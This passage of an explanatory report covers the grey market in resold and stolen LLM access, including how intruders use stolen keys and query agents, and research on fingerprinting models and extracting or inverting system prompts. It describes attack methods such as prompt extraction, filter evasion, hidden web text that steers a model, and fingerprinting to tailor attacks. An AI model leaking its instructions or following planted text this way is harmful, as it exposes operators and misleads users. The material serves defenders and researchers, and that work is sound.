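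Paid services were growing at the same time, and their users included academic researchers. Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language-model API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They also searched other public code for the shadow APIs' addresses, and by December 2025 they had found 187 research papers that used such services, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

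Nobody knows how big the market is now. Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives that figure in its headline but over 10,800 in its summary. One operator can run many servers, so neither figure is a count of businesses. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell access to Claude and other models. That count comes from one occupant, and the district is full of technology companies, so the ratio shouldn't be applied elsewhere. DT Next cites an estimate of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide but doesn't explain the method behind it.

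Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Anthropic had misunderstood what it found in February. In her view, proxies form a large grey market that operates openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. She sees the few Chinese AI companies accused of copying American models as some of its customers, and doesn't think proxies are mainly a tool they designed for copying. The 20,000-account network fits this view fairly well, because it also served unrelated customers. But her view is compatible with Anthropic's, since a company can buy from a market it didn't create, and a large buyer may help keep that market going.

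### Intruders, resellers and the $60 subscription

Google found that intruders often leave the selling to someone else, who runs a gateway that combines stolen keys, meters each customer's use and resells access to subscribers. Google calls this gateway an "LLM Mixer". In one investigation, Google observed two separate groups working together this way, according to Infor.pl.

The split makes sense because an intruder has to find weaknesses in company systems, while a reseller has to handle payments, complaints and outages. It also means an intruder who steals a key already has somewhere to sell it, which helps explain how a leaked credential can end up in a reseller's pool within minutes. In another of Google's cases, Help Net Security reports, an intruder registered a web address that looked like it belonged to one of the victim's internal machines and used it to feed the company's AI access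 to a reseller. Anyone glancing at the victim's network records might have mistaken the traffic for the company's own.

One of these services charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, supposedly including the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google concluded from the price gap that the service could make a profit only by using stolen keys.

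The low price alone doesn't prove that the service uses stolen keys. A reseller can also undercut the official price with free credits or shared subscriptions, and the service that Okta studied charged a far smaller fraction of it. Google's better evidence is that it traced stolen keys to this service from the supplier behind the bill of nearly $1 million described earlier. The reseller would need to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to cover that bill. The service also announced several outages, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. This evidence makes Google's conclusion about this service convincing, but it doesn't show that every cheap reseller deals in stolen keys.

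Prices elsewhere are even lower. Lenhard found a package offering $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. He gives the rate as 13 cents per dollar of usage, but it works out to 0.13 yuan, or roughly two US cents. The ten cheapest relays on his list had median discounts of 94% to 98%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, Qian attributes such prices to a combination of stolen credentials, cheaper models passed off as expensive ones and the resale of customers' data.

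### Who buys

Many buyers live where the service isn't available. OpenAI doesn't allow direct use of its API from China, Russia or Iran, among other places. Someone in China who tries to register with Anthropic needs software to disguise their location, usually can't pay with a Chinese bank card and may fail a later identity check. Resellers accept the payment apps that people in China already use. Academics and engineers at Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*). Most of what these buyers send is presumably ordinary work.

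Others want a lower price. A student or independent researcher may find the official API too expensive even where it's available, and running a coding agent all day can use a lot of tokens.

Criminals who buy access through a reseller pay less, and they are harder to identify because the provider's records lead to the reseller's accounts. Anthropic says that in April 2026 a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to pose as real people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio got access through resellers and rotated it when needed. Groups suspected of spying set up similar arrangements themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, use software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and splits their cost.

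The remaining buyers are firms that want a model's answers as training data. They send far more requests than anyone else, and the other three groups' traffic helps hide theirs.

Payments often reveal little about who the parties are. Shadow APIs typically take money through an individual's Alipay or WeChat account, and the reseller that Okta studied accepted cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reports in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) that cryptocurrency is helping the Chinese market as a whole to function.

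### What the reseller can read and sell

A reseller can read everything its customers send. Encryption protects a request on its way to the reseller's gateway and again on its way to the provider, but the gateway has to handle the plain text in between. If the customer is using a coding assistant, that text can include a company's source code and sometimes its passwords. A dishonest reseller could also alter an answer before passing it on, which would be especially dangerous if a coding agent then acted on it.

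The conversations are also worth money, because a record of a long coding session, with its questions, answers and corrections, is useful for training another model. Qian suggested that many operators offer cheap access mainly to attract customers whose conversations they can keep. But when she published in May 2026, her only evidence was claims by Chinese developers, and IBTimes UK notes that her research did not confirm that operators systematically collect and sell conversations.

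Anthropic's September report says that proxy service operators often save exchanges without their users' knowledge, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime had also used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts, which may be how Anthropic found out. If the report is right, at least one large buyer existed by the summer of 2026. The report doesn't show what share of resellers keep logs or how much they earn from them.

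Anthropic's case against another developer, MiniMax, is weaker. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, hid the connection and offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It infers that MiniMax did this to collect conversations for training. That could well be true, but a proxy run only for profit might offer the same models, since customers in China can get Chinese models without a proxy.

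Some people are exposed to these risks without choosing a reseller. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi. One of them, an engineer working on a system for a large state-owned company, entered internal code and valid credentials from several Chinese companies, and all of it went to Anthropic.

### Paying for one model and getting another

A buyer who asks a reseller for an expensive model can't easily check which model they get. The reseller can substitute a cheaper one and keep the difference in price, and a short, easy question may not reveal the switch.

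Zhang and colleagues compared three shadow APIs, chosen partly for their popularity, with the official services. They gave standard test questions to the models each one offered and ran every experiment three times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API, while what was supposed to be the same model scored about 37% through the three shadow APIs.

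A low score doesn't prove that a service swapped the model, because a badly run gateway could also damage the answers. So Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from the way it answers. They tested 24 combinations of service and model across three popular services. Eleven failed the check, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Fingerprinting can only show which model is likely to be answering, and the team doesn't claim to know what the sellers intended. They also warn against applying the results to the 14 services they didn't test. Still, the failures are a problem for the three services' customers and for anyone who relies on research done through them, since a paper might report that a model is safe or unsafe when the researchers had tested a different one.

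Testing a service before buying gives limited protection, because the operator can change the model the next day. Buyers also usually have no one to hold responsible. Individuals who hadn't disclosed a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services in the study, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

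## What can an intruder learn inside a stolen account, and how would its owner notice?

An intruder in a stolen account can see everything its owner keeps there. That may include years of conversations, uploaded files and private assistants, which are versions of the chatbot that a user has set up with their own instructions and documents. A company's account may also hold fine-tuned models, the datasets used to train them, and logs of what staff and customers typed. Someone who buys a new account or rents access from a reseller can question the model but can't see other customers' data, and could not learn most of this through questioning alone.

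Many thieves want only the computation a stolen account provides, but some want its contents. According to ITmedia, Google's September report on AI misuse describes spies and data thieves who target companies' own models, training data, prompts and retrieval systems, which find passages in a company's documents for a model to use. SecurityBrief US lists healthcare, government, media and technology organisations among the victims of such thefts.

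### Chat accounts, API keys and cloud identities

A personal chat account exposes mostly one person's work. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire points out that a heavy user's account may hold years of prompts and files, some of them sensitive corporate work, and may also have integrations. An integration lets the chatbot read other sources, such as the user's email or shared drive, so a thief could ask the chatbot to search the user's mailbox without having the password to it.

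Criminals have many such accounts to choose from. Okta examined data that had been stolen from 5,871 infected computers and shared for free on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. It found 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services on 404 of the machines, and 164 of those tokens hadn't expired. Some of the 164 probably no longer worked because their owners had logged out. Okta also concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google's general login tokens. Those were on 4,144 machines and also open Gmail and other services unrelated to AI.

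A project API key usually exposes less, as with the furniture shop's key, but some keys give access to material that the provider stores for its customers. Truffle Security found that certain Google keys could open uploaded files and cached data, which is text a customer leaves with the provider to avoid resending it with every request. Developers had published many of these keys on purpose, because the keys had only identified a project for billing, for instance when a website displayed a Google map. If someone later switched on the Gemini API in the same project, the old key could use it too, and the owner got no warning, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026).

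Quokka, a mobile security company, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, but the count doesn't show how many could reach Gemini. The only harm Truffle Security (2026) later described was unexpectedly large bills, so it isn't clear whether anyone used the keys to read files.

A stolen API key can also give an intruder access to a company's private models. Auth0, which makes login software, warns that the owner can lose more than computing power when a key is tied to custom models, internal prompts or data pipelines.

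A cloud identity, the account of a person or program at a cloud company, can expose the most. ITmedia reports that the intruder who used the leaked GitHub token described earlier searched the victim's data warehouse, a large store of company records, for tables containing API keys and other credentials. The intruder then built an AI retrieval system to search the victim's data, and the victim paid for it.

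Cloud intruders commonly seek company data. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that attackers targeted data in 73% of the cloud-related incidents that Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025. That figure includes incidents that didn't involve AI.

### What intruders do after getting in

Intruders usually begin by learning about the system and the network around it, and working out what they can control, before deciding how to act. MITRE calls this Discovery in ATLAS.

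Intruders with a stolen AI credential often start with the tiny test requests described earlier. By 2026, some attackers were limiting the model's answer to a single token, according to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*. In the 2024 Laravel case, the test requests also confirmed that the model service was active, according to Wiz. The intruders also checked whether the account was logging its model requests. Intruders then list the models the account can run, and either use those already enabled or request access to more, according to the security company Red Canary.

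*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 case, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker held a long-term key to a cloud identity. The attacker checked the account's permissions and found that they didn't include the AI models. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the paperwork for model access in the administrator's console. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, more than 1,600 a second, before the provider's rate limits slowed them. CrowdStrike thought many of the requests came from a reseller's customers, because they varied in length and went to several models in several regions. The attacker also kept sending small requests to check that the service was still running.

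Intruders with cloud access also look for more credentials. Help Net Security reports that in one of Google's November cases, the attacker searched a data warehouse for database credentials, administrator passwords and columns with sensitive contents. Others searched code repositories and secret managers, which are programs that store companies' keys. MITRE classifies credential theft under Credential Access and the gathering of models and data under Collection, but in these cases one database search could do both.

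Attackers now heavily automate some of this work. Google found a server with a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including cloud and AI keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. After breaking into a company's cloud systems, another group used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours.

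An intruder who expects the owner to cancel the stolen credential will want another way to keep access, which MITRE calls Persistence. Attackers in the November cases created extra accounts, and one attacker disguised theirs as an internal tool for reducing bills. The intruder with the GitHub token created a service account with editing rights and exported its key, so cancelling the token alone would not have locked that intruder out. MITRE's definition emphasises poisoned training data and altered models, but these attackers used ordinary cloud accounts.

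According to Google's report, as quoted in TechRadar, one attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. An owner who checks only existing accounts could miss most of the ones that attacker used.

### Asking an agent what it can reach

An AI agent can save an intruder much of this searching. The model receives a description of each tool, so the agent can usually list its tools for anyone who asks, and it can also use them on request. MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

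Suppose the furniture shop gives its staff an assistant that searches orders, company documents and the payroll folder through a single account with access to all three. A warehouse worker can't open the payroll folder directly, but a thief with the worker's session token could ask the assistant what the managers earn, and it might look up the answer. The shop could add an instruction to the system prompt to keep salaries private, but users can sometimes get around such instructions. It is safer for the payroll tool to check which user is asking and refuse the warehouse worker, whatever the model requests. If an agent is open to the internet, an attacker can exploit the same weakness without a stolen login, as METR's attacker could by prompting an agent for its key.

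Attackers are looking for such openings. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server can be set up to let a model read files, query a database or run commands. The security company Pillar Security put decoy AI systems on the internet and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. By the end of January, attempts to explore MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic. Decoys show what attackers look for, but not how often they find a real server that is unprotected.

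### Signs an owner could notice

Requests made with a stolen key are valid, so no single request looks wrong. Shivam lists patterns that might reveal the theft: a sudden rise in requests, use of models the company doesn't normally use, requests from unfamiliar regions, or activity outside working hours. These signs are clearest in a small project with steady usage, but they are weak evidence in a company where staff try new models every week.

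Changes to an account's settings are often a better sign of an intrusion than its traffic. Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to AI accounts and services, and TechRadar reports that Google wants them to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical event. An alert on activation should cause few false alarms at a company that doesn't use language models in its cloud account, and it arrives before most of the spending. New service accounts, new keys and requests for larger quotas deserve the same attention.

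An owner who waits for the invoice will notice the theft much too late. PYMNTS's *The CFO’s Guide to LLMjacking* argues that ordinary payment controls weren't built for fraudulent charges that grow at machine speed. An accounts department checks that a bill comes from a genuine supplier and matches what the company ordered. A bill for stolen AI use does come from a genuine supplier, and if the service charges by use, there may be no fixed order to compare it with.

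The owner of a personal chat account has fewer records to check. They might see conversations they didn't start, a login from an unknown device, or a usage allowance that runs out early. According to Okta, some providers automatically log users out and remove their payment cards when they detect a hijacked account, so an unexplained logout may be the first sign.

An intruder who only reads data is much harder to notice. Google Cloud reports that 45% of the intrusions in Mandiant's sample ended in data theft with no immediate demand for money, and that these intruders often stayed for a long time. One spying group kept access to a victim for over two years.

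### What each safeguard stops

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a leaked one. Google Cloud reports that in late 2025, attackers entered one victim's systems with Amazon keys that had probably leaked in 2022. Keys that expired after an hour would have stopped working long before then. A program can get short-lived credentials through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. It receives an access token that soon expires and a refresh token for obtaining the next one. Okta recommends keeping the refresh token in the computer's protected password store.

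Making credentials expire doesn't help much while the thief controls the machine that fetches new ones, and malware can also steal the refresh tokens used to get them. Google Cloud describes attackers who went from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud account in less than 72 hours. They abused the trust between the cloud platform and a service that builds and releases software. Companies often set up this trust to avoid permanent keys.

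Giving each project its own key makes a theft easier to notice and less disruptive to stop. An extra $1,000 a day stands out in a project that normally spends $6, but not on a shared account like METR's, where very large evaluations were normal. The owner can also cancel the stolen key without breaking programs that use other keys. Separate keys don't help if the company keeps them all in one file or gateway and the thief gets into it.

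Narrow permissions would have prevented the problem with Google's map keys, since a key that works only for maps can't read Gemini files. But by default, each new key worked for every service enabled in the project. Truffle Security reports that the Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, and that Google planned to stop supporting standard keys by September. Owners can restrict some keys further, for example to one model or to the company's own network addresses. A thief can still do whatever the key allows, however, and an address restriction fails if the thief works from inside the company's network. The right to change permissions needs the strictest protection. In CrowdStrike's case, the attacker was able to raise the account's permissions, so the original restriction only caused a delay.

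A passkey is a phishing-resistant login that keeps a secret on the user's device and works only with the genuine site's address, so a fake page receives nothing it can reuse. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that members of a programme that gives security specialists its most permissive cyber models had to switch to passkeys or physical security keys, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*.

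Passkeys don't protect API keys, which work without a login, or session tokens that malware copies after the user has logged in. Criminals can also phone a help desk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a reset. A newer safeguard ties the session token to one device, so a copy won't work elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add support too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage.

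Secret scanning searches code for strings that look like keys. Okta used a free scanner, TruffleHog, to find 24 working AI keys in its sample of stolen data. Google Cloud reports that attackers use the same program, so the owner has to find an exposed key before they do. Scanners work best before code leaves the programmer's computer. They can't search a contractor's laptop they have no access to, and a key they find still works until somebody cancels it.

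Logs help an owner work out what happened, provided the intruder can't erase them. An intruder with an administrator's credentials often can, so a company should send copies of its logs to a separate account, where nobody can alter them with everyday credentials. Investigators can then find accounts that the intruder created and deleted within minutes. Logs don't stop an attack by themselves, and it is hard to decide what to record. If they hold only the time and size of each request, investigators can't tell what information the intruder got from the model. Keeping every conversation in full solves this but creates another store of private text that someone could steal.

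### An alert, a faster alert and a cap

A numerical example makes spending controls easier to compare. A project that normally spends $180 a month, as the Mexican developers' did, averages 25 cents an hour over 30 days. Suppose a thief begins spending $100 an hour, 400 times that rate, at the start of the sixteenth day. If the owner finds out only from the invoice at the end of the month, the thief gets 15 days of computation, worth about $36,000.

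Suppose the owner instead chooses one of three controls. A monthly alert sends a message when the month's spending reaches $360, twice the usual total. An hourly alert checks spending every hour and sends a message if it exceeds $5. A hard cap disables the key at the same $360 limit. The project has already spent $90 when the theft begins. The last column assumes that the owner is asleep and doesn't cancel the key until 9 a.m.

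| Control | When it acts | Thief's spending by then | Thief's spending by 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly alert at $360 | 2:42 a.m. | About $270 | $900 |
| Hourly alert at $5 | 1 a.m. | $100 | $900 |
| Hard cap at $360 | 2:42 a.m. | About $270 | About $270 |

The hourly alert is the quickest, but its speed saves only $170, and only if someone is awake to act on it. If the theft starts at midnight on a Friday night and nobody reads messages until 9 a.m. on Monday, the thief has 57 hours to run up a $5,700 bill, whichever alert is set. The cap still limits the loss to about $270. It would have helped the Mexican developers even more, because their bill grew by an average of roughly $1,700 an hour and the thief would have reached the cap in under ten minutes.

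These figures assume the provider measures usage immediately. If the measurements arrive six hours late, the thief can spend another $600 before any of the three controls takes effect.

The cap is also the most disruptive control when the owner has a good reason to spend more. Suppose there is no thief and, on the sixteenth day, the owner pays an extra $200 to process an archive of old letters in four hours. The hourly alert goes off within an hour, and dealing with it takes someone a few minutes. The monthly alert doesn't go off until the 27th day, when ordinary spending takes the total past $360. The hard cap disables the key at the same moment, taking the project offline for more than three days unless the owner raises the limit. Setting the cap at $1,000 would avoid this, but the thief could then take about $900.

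For most small projects, an hourly alert and a cap well above the largest expected burst seem the best compromise. The owner still has to replace the key after a theft, or the thief can start again when the cap resets on the first of the month.

All three controls miss a thief who spends slowly. Someone who spent $4 a day on this key would add $120 a month, bringing the bill to $300 without triggering any of them. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew that an attacker who uses few tokens may go unnoticed. An intruder who logs in only to read old conversations may add nothing to the bill.

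## How can questions reveal which model is running and how it was set up?

The customer who asked about her sofa can't see which model is answering her or what instructions the shop gave it. She could probably learn a good deal about both by asking well-chosen questions.

Attackers have a reason to identify the model behind a product, because products built on the same model tend to share its weaknesses. According to MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, this applies especially to large general-purpose models, which cost too much for most companies to train themselves.

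Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese point out in *LLMmap* (2024) that an attacker who knows the model can also prepare where the target can't see. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can download a copy and develop an attack on it. If they aren't, the attacker can open an account with the model's provider and practise there. The target's logs then show only the finished attack and the few questions that identified the model.

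The team tried this on a private copy of a chat application that searches the web. They correctly identified the application's model with eight questions. They then used a downloaded copy of that model to write hidden text tailored to it, and planted the text in a test web page. When the application read the page, it recommended an invented cryptocurrency to the user. This single demonstration shows that the sequence can work, but not how often it would.

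### Model families and output categories

MITRE lists two techniques in ATLAS for learning what kind of model a system uses. One of them, Discover AI Model Family, is finding out the model's general family, such as Llama or GPT. The attacker may read it in documentation, or send carefully constructed inputs and analyse the responses. MITRE rates this technique "feasible" and Valid Accounts "realized". The "feasible" rating probably means MITRE knows of no real attack that depended on identifying the family.

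Discover AI Model Ontology means learning the categories a model can output, such as the types of object an image classifier recognises. An attacker can query the model until every category has appeared, or find the list in a configuration file. Suppose the furniture shop uses a classifier to sort photos of returned goods into "scratch", "stain", "tear" and "no damage". A customer who uploads enough photos and sees the results will learn all four labels, and therefore what a fraudulent photo has to show. MITRE applies this technique only to predictive models, presumably because a chatbot has no fixed list of answers.

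### Asking a model its name

Chatbots often give the wrong answer when asked which model they are. Pasquini and his co-authors found that only a few of the models they tested could name themselves. Most of those gave just a family name, and only one gave its exact version. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

When asked what they were, some models named a competitor or its product. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 answered that it came from Google DeepMind. This usually happens because developers train models on text generated by other companies' models, including sentences about who made those models.

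A wrong answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini gave the wrong name, but the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi", so the question distinguished two models from the same family.

### Fingerprinting with eight questions

LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and his co-authors, uses this idea more systematically. The team first looked for questions that get different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt and random settings. They searched about 50 candidates for a combination that worked well together and chose eight. Some ask about the model's training, and others are requests that a well-behaved model should refuse. Refusals are useful because each model tends to word them in its own way, and a system prompt changes that wording very little.

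The second step is to collect answers from known models. The team took 42 model versions, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic, and placed each in many simulated applications. The applications had different system prompts and randomness settings, and some added retrieved documents or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The team used entirely separate set-ups for training and testing, so the tool couldn't succeed by memorising how a particular application behaved.

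In the third step, a program converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learns which patterns belong to which model. To identify an unknown model, an attacker asks it the eight questions and gives the answers to the network.

LLMmap picked the right version from 42 candidates 95.3% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing. Three questions were enough for 90% accuracy. The tool did worst on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with closely related ones, including one that another company had made by fine-tuning it.

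Those figures assume that the model is one of the 42. A second version of LLMmap stores a numerical signature for each model and looks for the closest match, so a user can add a new release without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on and 81% for models whose signatures the team added afterwards. The 81% figure is the better guide to everyday use because companies often release new models. The team also ran all its tests on its own simulated applications, whereas a commercial product might add filters or refuse off-topic questions.

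Later results are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues relied on LLMmap in their 2026 study of shadow APIs, described earlier. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested LLMmap on the harder task of identifying the original from which a modified model was made. LLMmap ranked the correct original first in 5 of 22 cases and among its top three in 11. An attacker may therefore identify a standard model easily but have trouble tracing a heavily adapted one.

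### Testing whether two models are the same

A customer who pays for a particular model may want to check whether the service is really running it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical two-sample test. The customer collects answers from both a trusted copy of the model and the service, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

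Chance matters because a model rarely gives the same long answer twice. The test therefore compares answers within each set as well as between the sets. For any two answers to the same prompt, let $k$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If $P$ is the trusted copy and $Q$ is the service, the distance between them is

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the average for two answers from the service, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average for one answer from each.

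Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. Two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the service at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the service were running the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the customer can mix the two sets together, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the distance again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a distance chance alone tends to produce. If only ten of the thousand random divisions give a distance of 6 or more, the two models very probably differ.

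Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some alterations added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Others used quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to reduce running costs. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It detected the mildest form of quantisation much less often.

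Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. Across 13 models, the test caught every swap except some within the Llama family. For the closest Llama pairs, it succeeded about three times in four. Models from the same family usually gave more similar answers than models of the same size, so the distance can also suggest an unknown model's family, even when the service returns only text.

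### Checking what a vendor is serving

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 endpoints differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of the smallest model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

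A failed test doesn't show what a company changed or whether customers are worse off. Quantisation can leave a model almost as accurate, and a company may have a good reason to adjust its settings. But at the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that might affect the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, and its endpoints passed every test. The team disclosed this connection and said it had not shared the results with any of the companies before publication.

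Customers can also use the test to check whether a service has changed, by saving a set of answers and comparing them with new ones a month later. This works for closed models too, because the reference is the service's own earlier output. Customers who buy access through a reseller can use the official API as the reference, if they can reach it.

Researchers who publish safety results have a particular reason to check which model is running. Zhang and colleagues tested shadow APIs and found that scores for harmful answers ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's to nearly twice as high. They recommend that researchers disclose which endpoint they used and verify it where feasible.

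### Can an operator disguise a model?

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence in which the application scans the model's answers for two signs of fingerprinting: the name of a model or its maker, and standard refusal phrases. If it finds either, it sends a fixed reply or an answer from a different, randomly chosen model. Both options cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The answers from other models worked better because they misled the tool.

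This defence fails if the attacker switches to other kinds of question. When the team replaced the questions that triggered it, LLMmap was about as accurate as before. Even 30 ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding a synonym, chosen at random from a public collection, were enough to identify the model about 90% of the time. An application can't block such requests without becoming useless, and they wouldn't look suspicious in its logs.

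Changing the model itself probably hides its identity better, as the results in *Beyond QA Matching* suggest. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own purposes may get this protection without intending to.

A reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model could watch for well-known test questions and forward only those to the expensive one. A buyer can make this harder by testing with prompts from their own work, which the reseller cannot easily recognise as tests.

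### Why system prompts leak

An attacker who knows which model is running may still want the instructions that turn it into a particular product. The model treats these instructions differently from a user's message only because it was trained to. Developers also train models to repeat or translate text on request, and no separate mechanism stops a model from repeating or translating its own instructions.

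Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often models reveal their prompts when asked, using 11 models and three collections of known prompts. They wrote five requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into a hundred more. They counted an extraction as successful if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. The average success rate ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B, a small early model, to 95% for the largest Llama 2 chat model. The rate for GPT-4 was 86%, although it received the system prompt marked as separate from the user's message. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

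Those models are now old, and providers have had time to train newer ones to resist such requests, so the percentages can't be used to judge current products.

An operator can add a filter that blocks any answer containing part of the prompt. The researchers tested one that looked for five consecutive words or tokens from the prompt, and it completely stopped the original attack on three models, including GPT-4. They then asked models to alter the form of their answers so that the filter would find no match. Alpaca-7B couldn't follow these instructions well enough to leak anything, but the largest Llama 2 model still leaked between 68% and 80% of the prompts. More capable models can follow more elaborate instructions, which makes such a filter less reliable.

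### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

When asked for its instructions, a model may make some up. Invented instructions can look plausible, and an outsider can't compare the model's answer with the real prompt.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito dealt with this by checking whether differently worded requests produced the same text. If many do, the model is probably copying the text, since invented versions would tend to vary. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions for which they knew the real prompt, to estimate how much of the prompt an extraction contained by comparing it with other extractions of the same prompt. When the small model was at least 90% confident, it was right more than 90% of the time on most of the models for which they reported results, and about 80% of the time on Alpaca-7B.

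They also tried the idea on commercial chatbots, comparing extractions in several languages after translating them back into English. They could check the result for Claude 3 because Anthropic's Amanda Askell had publicly posted a version of its system prompt. The extracted text was very similar, but it lacked three sentences from the posted version and had one extra. Because the extractions in different languages agreed with one another, the researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt after Askell posted it.

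Agreement between responses shows only that the model repeats the same text. If an operator gave the model a false prompt to recite, every request might return that false prompt.

A recovered prompt can also help identify the model. The researchers gave each extracted prompt to six candidate models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the service's. This method identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

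### Reconstructing a prompt from probabilities

A model can reveal its prompt without repeating any of it. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that the probabilities for the next token contain information about all the preceding text. They replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the probabilities much later in each passage. The most likely next words hardly changed, but small differences remained among the thousands of unlikely ones. Most users never see those values, but a program can learn to interpret them.

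The team gave more than two million known prompts to Llama 2 and recorded the next-token probabilities for each. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities. On prompts it hadn't seen, it recovered 27% exactly, and many of its other guesses were close. The exact rate fell to about 10% on a separate set of programming prompts and 6% on a set of everyday chatbot requests. The experiments covered only prompts of up to 64 tokens, which is shorter than the roughly 200-word Claude 3 prompt that Askell posted.

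This approach is most useful against models that refuse to repeat their instructions. On the chat version of Llama 2, none of the 20 direct requests that Morris and colleagues tried recovered any prompt exactly, while their own method recovered 23%. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito recovered 45% of prompts exactly from the same model with direct requests, but they combined the results of 105 requests, and Morris and colleagues had explicitly told the model to keep its prompt private. The two teams also used different prompts and definitions of an exact match, so their results don't establish how well the chat model protects its prompt.

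An attacker also has to get the probabilities. Some APIs let customers raise the score of a chosen token, and the smallest increase that makes it the model's first choice shows how far its score was below the top one. Morris and colleagues repeated this for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, measuring each to 16 binary digits would take about half a million queries for one short prompt.

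*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs far fewer scores. A model calculates all its next-token scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so a few thousand of the scores contain the same information as the whole set. (Attackers can also use this fact to help recover some of a model's parameters.) For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team estimated that an attacker would need around 4,600 scores instead of 100,277.

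They used the savings to collect probabilities at many points in the answer, because some parts of a prompt have little influence on the first word but affect later ones. This raised the exact recovery rate on the Llama 2 chat model from 23% with the best earlier methods to 51%, and on programming prompts from 17% to 60%. Recovery was lower on the newer Llama 3, where the corresponding rates in preliminary tests were 33% and 22%, and the rate for the chatbot requests was 5%. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes the prompt harder to recover.

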